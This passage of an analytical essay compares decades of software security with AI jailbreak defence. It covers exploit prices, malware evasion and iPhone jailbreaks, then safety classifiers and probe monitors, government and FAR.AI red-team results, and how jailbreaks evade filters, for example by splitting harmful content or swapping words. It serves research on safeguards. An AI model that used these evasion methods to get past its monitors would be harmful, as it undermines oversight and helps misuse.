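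These figures count discovered flaws, most of which no attacker ever used. They come from products written largely in C and C++, so they do not apply to software in general. In Android, the share fell a long way after Google began writing most new code in memory-safe languages, which is a structural change rather than a mitigation.

### Containing the browser

A browser has to process whatever a website sends it, including programs, so its makers expect some attacks to succeed. When Google released Chrome in 2008, it put the code that handles web pages in a sandbox, a separate process with very few rights. This process cannot open the user's files and has to go through a more trusted part of the browser for anything it needs. An attacker who takes it over still needs another flaw to get out. Unlike the earlier mitigations, which tried to prevent the first attack from succeeding, the sandbox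 limits the damage when it does.

Chrome's original sandbox protected the computer better than it protected websites from one another. Chrome sometimes handled pages from several sites in the same process, so an attacker who controlled that process might read the contents of a bank's page. The danger grew in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre, an attack that used the processor's discarded work to read memory without needing a bug in the browser. Later that year, Google turned on site isolation for nearly all desktop users. This gives each site its own process, which keeps other sites' secrets out of the memory an attacker can reach. Google accepted a roughly 10% increase in Chrome's memory use as a result.

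Attackers then targeted the software underneath the sandbox. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-days from 2025, found that all the browser sandbox escapes discovered that year relied on a flaw in the operating system or in the software for a particular graphics chip, rather than on a general weakness in the sandbox itself. The sandbox had become hard enough to break that attackers preferred to go around it, but this did not make phone users safer if their graphics software had a flaw.

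### Malware and antivirus software

A lot of malware needs no memory bug because the victim runs it willingly. Antivirus programs have to recognise it, but Cohen proved that no program can do this without error. Early products looked for signatures, sequences of bytes that appear in a known virus. This works only if every copy contains the same sequence. By 1990 some viruses encrypted most of their code with a new key for each copy and varied the short routine that decrypted it. Soon afterwards a virus writer known as Dark Avenger distributed a toolkit that added this ability to other people's viruses.

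Antivirus makers responded by running a suspicious program inside a simulated computer until it had decrypted itself, and then looking for the signature. Some virus writers made their viruses rewrite all of their code with each copy, so decryption no longer revealed a fixed signature.

Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does rather than by what its code looks like. If a newly arrived program starts encrypting hundreds of documents, the antivirus software can stop it. The method assumes that malware will misbehave while the detector is monitoring it, and that this behaviour looks different from legitimate work. Malware can wait before it acts, or check for signs that it is running in a simulated computer. Backup programs also read and rewrite thousands of files, so a detector that is too sensitive will block them.

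From the late 2000s, antivirus companies added reputation checks. The software on a user's computer sends a file's fingerprint to the company's servers, which look up how many other computers have the file, how old it is and who published it. Self-changing code is a disadvantage here, because a file found on no other computer looks suspicious. Attackers therefore began to exploit the reputation of trusted publishers and programs. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, signed parts of it with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. Other intruders use administration tools already on the victim's computer.

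Newer methods did not replace the older ones. Signatures are still an efficient way to stop old malware, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection now has to get past all of these checks.

### Counts of exploited zero-days

The record so far supports the argument's second premise, that software defence trailed attack and never reached worst-case security. It is harder to tell how much the mitigations helped. One obvious measure is the number of zero-days attackers use each year. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, above its level before 2021. At first sight, this suggests twenty-five years of mitigations achieved very little.

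But a zero-day enters the count only if someone notices the attack and makes it public, so a higher count can mean that attackers were busier or that defenders were better at catching them. Around the end of 2020, just before the totals rose, Apple and Google's Android team began routinely stating in their security notices which flaws attackers had already used. Google counted 14 zero-days in 2025 in devices at the edge of company networks, such as routers and security appliances, but considers this an underestimate because most of these devices cannot run detection software.

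Stronger defences can even raise the count of zero-days. Several exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws to take over one phone. Google counts each flaw separately, so one such chain adds at least as much to the total as three simple attacks on office software. Researchers also recovered more chains in full in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one of the flaws. Both effects contributed to the rise in mobile zero-days from 9 to 15.

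Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would produce the same drop. A record 43 of the 90 zero-days were in products for businesses. About half of these were in security and networking products, often because the product failed to check its input or a user's permissions. Attackers seem to have moved partly from well-defended targets to neglected ones.

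Memory-safety bugs made up about 35% of the exploited zero-days in Google's count, half the 70% in the Microsoft and Chrome figures. Google's count covers every kind of product, including many business systems where an attacker can inject a command instead of corrupting memory, so the lower share does not mean that the problem halved.

Apple's recent record is similarly hard to interpret. SecurityWeek reported that its products accounted for eight of the 90 zero-days in 2025. In late September 2026, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a newly patched flaw as only the second Apple zero-day of the year. But the year was not over, the two counts may use different criteria, and most iPhones in use did not yet have MIE.

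### What exploits cost

Exploit prices are a more direct measure of attack cost. Brokers buy exploits from their developers and resell them, mainly to governments, and some brokers publish the prices they will pay. The table shows the highest advertised prices for a way to take over an iPhone remotely.

| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
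| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million |

The requirements differ, since the later prices are for attacks that work without the victim clicking on anything, and the last one covers any smartphone, provided the buyer's customers can take it over with a text message. Even so, the advertised price rose at least tenfold between 2015 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by about a third. In October 2025, Apple doubled its highest standard reward for reporting a comparable attack to $2 million.

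The increase was not steady. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its price for one-click iPhone attacks from $1.5 million to $1 million and, for the first time, offered more for Android attacks than for iPhone attacks. Its founder said that iPhone exploits were flooding the market. In May 2020 the company stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many. Apple had been adding mitigations throughout this period, so more mitigations did not always mean fewer exploits for sale.

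Price lists have serious limits as evidence. They advertise offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how many sales are made or at what price. A broker may announce a very high figure for publicity and rarely pay it. Prices also depend on demand, so they rise when more governments want to spy on phones, even if exploits are no harder to make. Demand has probably grown, since Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to commercial spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time. The lists also concentrate on the hardest targets, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of breaking into a badly maintained router.

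The listed prices are also for new, exclusive exploits, and later users may pay far less. In September 2025 Apple wrote that there had never been a successful, widespread malware attack on the iPhone, and that spyware makers spent millions of dollars to reach very few people. In March 2026 researchers described Coruna, a kit with 23 exploits in five complete chains for older versions of iOS. SecurityWeek reported that Russian state actors had used it against Ukrainians, and the security company iVerify called its use the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

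Researchers disclosed a second kit two weeks later. According to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*, its users included suspected Russian state attackers and customers of a Turkish spyware vendor. iVerify (2026) estimated that up to 270 million devices still ran the affected versions of iOS, a count of exposed devices, not infected ones. By November, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reported that criminals were using spyware of this grade against ordinary people and accounted for most of the detections in one security report.

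Mitigations can make an exploit cost millions to develop, but copying it costs very little. Once it has leaked, people who have not installed the patch are safe only as long as nobody bothers to attack them.

### From free phone jailbreaks to rare ones

The history of phone jailbreaking is another record of attack cost, and it does not depend on brokers. Before people applied the word to AI, jailbreaking meant removing a phone maker's restrictions from one's own phone, for example to install unapproved apps. On an iPhone this takes an exploit, and hobbyists used to give such exploits away. In 2010 a programmer known as comex put one on a website. To jailbreak a phone, its owner only had to open the page in the phone's browser and move a slider. A malicious site could have used the same flaws to take over a visitor's phone. In February 2013 another group released a free tool called evasi0n,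 and people used it on nearly seven million devices in four days.

Free tools became less common and less convenient over the following decade. Many worked only on old versions of iOS, and some had to be run again each time the phone restarted. The most durable ones used flaws in the first code that runs when a phone starts. Apple builds this code into the chip and cannot patch it. In June 2026 researchers published such a method, usbliter8. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) described it as rare. According to IntoMobile (2026), the method needs a cable connection to the phone, and someone would have to combine it with other flaws to produce a full jailbreak.

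Companies that sell tools for breaking into phones have also had trouble with the newest models. ElcomSoft, which sells data-extraction software to investigators, reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that one of its tools works on older chips but fails on the A19 and M5, the generation that introduced MIE. Admitting this goes against the company's commercial interest, so the claim is fairly credible, though a rival may have a tool that works. Cellebrite writes that no reliable jailbreak remains for current versions of iOS and that scammers now sell fake ones. But Cellebrite wants to persuade app testers to buy its alternative, and the jailbreak that bypassed MIE shows that skilled researchers can still build one that works, at least until Apple patches it.

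Part of the decline has causes other than mitigations. Apple gradually added many of the features that people used to jailbreak their phones to get, so fewer owners had a reason to do it. Someone who finds a powerful iPhone exploit can also sell it or report it for a large reward instead of publishing it for free. Public jailbreaks would therefore have become rarer even if exploits had remained equally easy to develop. But these incentives don't easily explain why attackers now need chains of three or more flaws, or why Apple's team could not rebuild old chains on protected phones. Those two facts, together with the prices, make it likely that mitigations have made a fully updated phone much harder to attack.

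## How far jailbreak defence trails attack

The argument's first premise, that jailbreak defence trails attack, is still true, but the gap has narrowed for the best-defended models. Experts now need hours or days to break these models' safeguards, which once took minutes, while some other leading models remain very easy to break. The apparent size of the gap also depends on how one measures it.

### Three measures of the lag

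One measure is the time from a model's release to the first jailbreak that meets a stated definition. The result depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had already found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. If that counts as a break, it came before the release. The "fix this code" technique took at most three days to find, because the US government had acted on a report of it by 12 June. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The measure also depends on how many people try, so a model that nobody attacks can look secure.

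The time or money an attack takes is harder to measure but more informative. For phones, exploit prices give a rough estimate. For AI models, testers measure the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, or the money spent running the model during the search.

The easiest measure to calculate is the share of attempts that succeed. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the successes. The share therefore depends on the mix of attacks. Adding more fixed disguises to the test would lower it for the same model, although an attacker would stop using them.

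### Jailbreaks from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were sharing prompts that got past its refusals, often by having the model play a character. Developers trained their models to refuse the popular prompts, and users reworded them or disguised their requests in another way. Refusal training was the main obstacle to jailbreaks in these years, and people with no technical background often got past it. Developers who expected future models to help people make weapons wanted a defence that did not rely on the model's own refusals.

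### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a jailbreak defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden in a field such as chemistry. A language model used the rules to write many examples of harmless and harmful text, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

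Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none succeeded. But the prototype was expensive to run. It also refused too many harmless requests, which weakens the result, because a filter that blocked every request would have survived too.

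A revised version was more practical. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a demonstration of its classifiers on eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers therefore did not provide worst-case security, but they made a universal jailbreak rare and hard to find. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, so the person who found the universal jailbreak probably spent a small fraction of that.

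The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came out in January 2026. Attackers had learned to split harmful material into innocent-looking pieces, or to have the model replace dangerous words with harmless ones, so that the answer looked fine on its own. The new classifier checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This takes a lot of computing, so a much lighter detector screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the classifier uses half as much computing as the model itself but runs on only 2% of the traffic, it adds 1% to the total. Anthropic reported roughly a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with running the classifier on everything.

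Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the new system. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic ran both sets of tests on its own product. The tests concerned weapons and did not cover hacking, a field in which harmful requests are harder to tell from harmless ones. Still, the two generations show that a developer can greatly reduce the burden on users without making the safeguards easy to break.

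### Layers and the safety margin

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the same two-stage design. A detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. When it flags something, a separate language model reads the conversation, and the decision to block depends on both verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026. If the model's internal activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while another check decides whether to block it. The filtering theorem of Ball and colleagues does not cover safeguards that monitor internal activity. To get past them, an attacker has to disguise the text of a request and also hide what the model is doing with it.

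Refusal training and monitoring add further obstacles. OpenAI expects a serious hacking operation to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who has to find a new jailbreak for each exchange needs far more effort than one with a technique that keeps working.

Developers who choose a wider safety margin for a classifier accept more blocked harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, one threshold might catch 90 of them and wrongly block 1,000 harmless requests. A more cautious threshold might cut the missed harmful requests from ten to one but wrongly block 20,000 harmless ones.

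For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
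| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin consists mostly of low-risk requests that the classifiers block anyway. It also gives some protection against minor jailbreaks, because the answers those jailbreaks unblock are of little use for an attack.

This protection inconveniences users. After Amazon researchers reported the "fix this code" technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The cyber safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences legitimate users.

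Even cautious safeguards miss some misuse or catch it late. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark in which models try to build exploits for flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, its monitoring caught 94.8% of those in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. An attacker would not need a jailbreak to get help with the 19.4% that it missed, unless the model itself refused. Because the cases were so difficult, that figure does not show how often harmful requests get an answer in practice.

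### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Jailbreaks have come to require more work, however. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

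Two systems are too few to show a trend, and biology is among the best-defended fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards also do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

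The institute's 2026 results concern hacking, including long tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools:

| Model | Expert effort | What AISI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Six hours | A universal jailbreak, including for multi-step tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which completed long tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then sometimes several harmful steps, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

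The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The tests were too different for these times to be used to rank the three models. The testers of GPT-5.6 Sol had information that a real attacker lacks: they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The testers of Fable 5 were adapting their methods to long tasks in a short period, and AISI warned that the time they took did not measure how strong the safeguards were. AISI was still working on the model when Anthropic published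 the results.

GPT-5.6 illustrates how much harder defence can be than attack. Before the launch, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. The best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, compared with about 83% when nothing blocked it. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak solved none. Yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often in hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

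The first premise therefore holds in that skilled testers have kept finding ways through, but developers are making some progress. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a modest goal by the standards of seL4, but a large improvement on ten minutes. Attackers are improving too. Anthropic has reported that government testers built automated systems that can refine a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

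Public evidence about newer models may also become scarcer. eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI did not get to examine Claude Fable 5.1 before its release, so it could not find problems in time for the safeguards to be changed before launch. The tests described here predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and their results may not apply to either model.

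### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Developers' own tests are hard to compare because each company chooses its own attacks and definitions. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

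The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and the team excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

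1. It tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests per field and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the field. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54.

The results divided the models into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average search cost per jailbreak found at random |
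|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, though the expert had not tailored them to any model. They mostly succeeded in the same places as the random search, but more often. Newer versions were not always safer. In biology, ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks of the earlier Grok 4.3 and none were of Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

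The average costs are what the team spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. At $58 each, 63 jailbreaks imply a total of about $3,700. The average was lower in some fields, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts it at $24 for hacking, the cheapest field for Grok 4.5. But an attacker who needs only one jailbreak also has to test it on enough requests to be confident it is reliable. For such an attacker, Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak of any of the four models.

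The $14,200 figure is an estimated minimum, because there were no successful jailbreaks from which to calculate an average cost. It comes from a standard calculation for events that have not yet been observed. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). So after 1,000 failures, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 1,000. Timm and colleagues used this limit to calculate the least an attacker should expect to spend on the search. The real cost could be much higher, or no combination of these techniques might work at all.

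The automated graders also made the test stricter than it looks. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61% and fail the test. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Grader error is unlikely to explain the zeros for the other two models, because human checks of 200 responses from their close predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no real jailbreaks.

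On the other hand, the low prices may understate what it costs to get real help with a weapon. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some of the jailbroken answers may have been detailed and wrong.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published AISI's finding that it could produce a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking in every round of testing. In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the same model. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different things. FAR.AI tested whether someone could break the safeguards by combining a fixed set of known techniques, without learning from the results. AISI tested whether experts could find any technique that worked if they studied the safeguards and changed their approach after each failure.

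Learning from each refusal makes the search much shorter, as with the filter that checked ten yes-or-no features. AISI's testers had unusually detailed feedback of this kind. Before FAR.AI began, OpenAI had also worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so the two teams did not face exactly the same safeguards.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every request AISI tried. A clean result in FAR.AI's test is good evidence that a model will stop people who copy techniques from the internet, but weak evidence that it will stop skilled attackers. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard, not as proof of security.

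For the same reason, breaking GPT-5.6 Sol could cost less than the estimated $14,200. If an expert who charges $200 an hour could do it in ten hours, the jailbreak would cost $2,000, about a seventh as much. Without AISI's view of the safeguards, a real attacker would probably need longer than AISI did, but nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

### When an attack is worth the cost

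An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will attack when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. The cost of finding a jailbreak is mostly incurred once, but the attacker may gain each time they use it. If finding it costs F, each use costs m, and each use brings an average gain of g, then n uses are worthwhile when n × g > F + n × m, or equivalently, when the average gain per use, g, is greater than F/n + m.

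If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,200 and it is used 1,000 times, the search costs $14.20 per use. A criminal who expects to make $50 from each use will pay that, provided that the running costs are low. If the developer notices and blocks the technique after ten uses, the cost rises to $1,420 per use, and the same criminal loses money. Detection and account bans can therefore raise the cost of each use a hundredfold, even if finding the jailbreak remains just as easy. They matter less against someone who wants to build a weapon and may need only one successful project. Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per use, since people who get it from somebody else pay nothing for the search.

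In the second case, the attacker can choose among models. FAR.AI estimates that breaking the four models costs $58, $278, more than $14,200 and more than $14,200. If any of them would do, the attacker pays $58, or about six cents per use over 1,000 uses. If OpenAI made its model a hundred times harder to break, this attacker would still pay $58. The price would rise only if the maker of the cheapest model to break improved its safeguards, and then only to $278. Open-weight models may lower the price further, because their users can remove the safeguards themselves.

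This seriously weakens any defence that each company builds separately, but only if the models are interchangeable. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time. An attacker who needs that level of skill gains little from an easy jailbreak of a weaker model. Biology was also an exception in FAR.AI's test. Even the two models that were easy to jailbreak in other areas resisted there, so an attacker limited to the four tested models and that search method would have had no easy target.

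## How insecure systems stay usable

Attackers kept breaking into computers during the decades when people came to depend on them. The argument's third premise is that people could bear the losses. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote that a competent attacker could destroy or steal most of the information on almost any computer connected to a network. Buyers still would not spend much money or put up with much inconvenience to improve security, and Lampson took this as strong evidence that they were not losing much from bad security.

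### Locks, police and acceptable losses

Lampson compared computers with houses. Most houses are easy to break into, and locks only discourage casual intruders. Burglars are caught often enough to make burglary a poor way to make a living, which keeps it down. In this account, a criminal weighs the value of the goods against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Owners make a similar calculation. If a $1,000 laptop has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the expected loss is $20, so protection that costs $50 a year is not worth buying. A safe deposit box at a bank is much more secure, but it is so inconvenient that people use it only for things they rarely need. Lampson concluded that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers matter more than preventing attacks. He made an exception for national security, where the stakes are much higher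 and no police or courts can punish the attacker.

However, punishment explains less about cybercrime than about burglary. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary by researchers who have measured these crimes since 2012, states that most cybercriminals operate with impunity. Something else must therefore have kept the losses down.

### Slow institutions around fast computers

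The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) thinks much of the protection comes from outside the computers. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, he asked why none of the giant disasters that experts had long predicted had happened. Part of his answer is that online transactions are tied to slower institutions in the physical world. Faxed signatures are very easy to forge, but businesses relied on them for years because a single forgery can seldom do serious harm. The signature usually belongs to a deal that also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, any of which may expose the fraud.

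Criminals have to deal with the physical world too. To exploit an attack on a large scale, they usually need accomplices, for example to launder the money, and each one adds to the chance that someone will make a stupid mistake.

Odlyzko went further in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* (excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America*, 2019). He argued that simple tools for strengthening security had existed for decades, but most organisations had not used them and nothing terrible had followed. He asked whether any cyberattack had harmed a large population as much as Hurricane Maria harmed Puerto Rico in 2017.

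Odlyzko did not expect this to last forever, and told Communications of the ACM that "there will surely be" a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". He argued that governments should weigh such an attack against earthquakes, wars and other disasters, and prepare to recover from all of them, while businesses should concentrate on ordinary crime and keep good backups.

The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the description of the past but doubted that it would hold in the future. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (Schneier, 2019), he worried that computer security will become a matter of life and death once computers act on their own in the physical world.

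### Why most users escape harm

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011), gives the most precise explanation. It addresses why an estimated fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year, even though security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link and most people have very weak links. In one survey, 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password.

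Their answer is that most attackers go after crowds and not individuals. The model works like this:

1. An attacker picks a method, such as guessing common passwords, and tries it on n users at a total cost of C. Reaching millions of people costs little more than reaching thousands, so n is large.
2. Each user i falls for the attack with probability pᵢ. The more effort the user puts into defence, the lower this is.
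3. If user i falls for it, the attacker can take an amount Gᵢ. This is at most what the user loses, and it is less if several attackers get into the same account.
4. The user's bank, or another service provider, detects and stops the fraud with probability s.
5. The attacker's expected profit is (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C. An attacker who wants money will use the method only if this is above zero.

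Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 on a campaign that reaches a million users, and 100 of them fall for it, with $200 each to steal. If banks stop half of the thefts, the criminal takes $10,000 and makes a profit of $5,000. If banks stop 90%, the criminal takes $2,000, loses $3,000 and has no reason to run the campaign again. The 100 careless users are then safe, although none of them has become more careful. Users who learn to spot the trick can also protect those who don't. If 80 of the 100 learn to spot it and banks still stop only half of the thefts, the other 20 bring in $2,000, again less than the campaign costs.

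Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-efforts defence, because the attacker's return depends on the combined efforts of all users. Their example is people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100 and 100 attackers have had the same idea, each can expect to make $1 for every million people attacked, so hardly anyone will lose money because of this terrible password.

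A thief who breaks into a bank account must also get the money out. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, argued that this is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a stolen transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

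An attacker who tailors attacks to individuals also has to find people worth the effort. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as in the whole population.

The model covers only strangers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and well-resourced groups that pursue one target for months. Such an attacker looks for the victim's weakest defence, so the weakest-link rule applies again.

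AI could also weaken the model's conclusions about ordinary criminals. Tailored attacks were expensive because a person had to study each victim. A language model can cheaply read a victim's public posts and write a convincing message, so some attacks that used to lose money may become profitable.

### What cybercrime costs

If the premise is right, losses should be modest compared with the benefits of using computers. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton, Böhme and colleagues, 2019) estimated what cybercrime costs a typical citizen each year. Tax and welfare fraud, which people now commit by computer, cost in the low hundreds of euros or dollars. Payment fraud cost tens, and crimes that computers had made possible cost tens of cents. Defences against these last two types cost tens of dollars.

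The overall picture was the same as in the group's first study, in 2012. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton 2019), a talk by a member of the group, summarised the position as "defence costs outweigh actual losses". Losses might have been much higher without the defences, which weakens the comparison. The group still thought it rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on responding to crime, especially on catching the people who run the infrastructure that other criminals use.

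More recent figures, from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), are less comforting. Americans and others reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, five times the $4.2 billion of 2020. Complaints rose by only about a quarter over the same period, so better reporting explains little of the increase. The total comes to about $60 per US resident, but the average loss per complaint was $20,699. Among people aged 60 and over it was about $38,000, which for many of them is a large part of their savings.

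Fraud made up about 85% of these losses, and fake investments alone cost victims $8.6 billion. Much of this fraud works by deceiving people, so the increase is weak evidence that software has become less secure. But it shows that losses can grow quickly when criminals find a way to avoid payments that banks can reverse. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, and banks can't reverse those payments.

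Fast action helps when banks are involved. Security Point Break (2026) reported that an FBI team froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it handled in 2025. But $1.16 billion equals less than 6% of the losses that victims reported that year.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and ransomware

Two attacks in 2017 came closer to the disasters that experts had predicted. In May, a worm called WannaCry encrypted files on computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. In June, NotPetya spread from Ukraine to large companies elsewhere. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back even if they paid. The British and US governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

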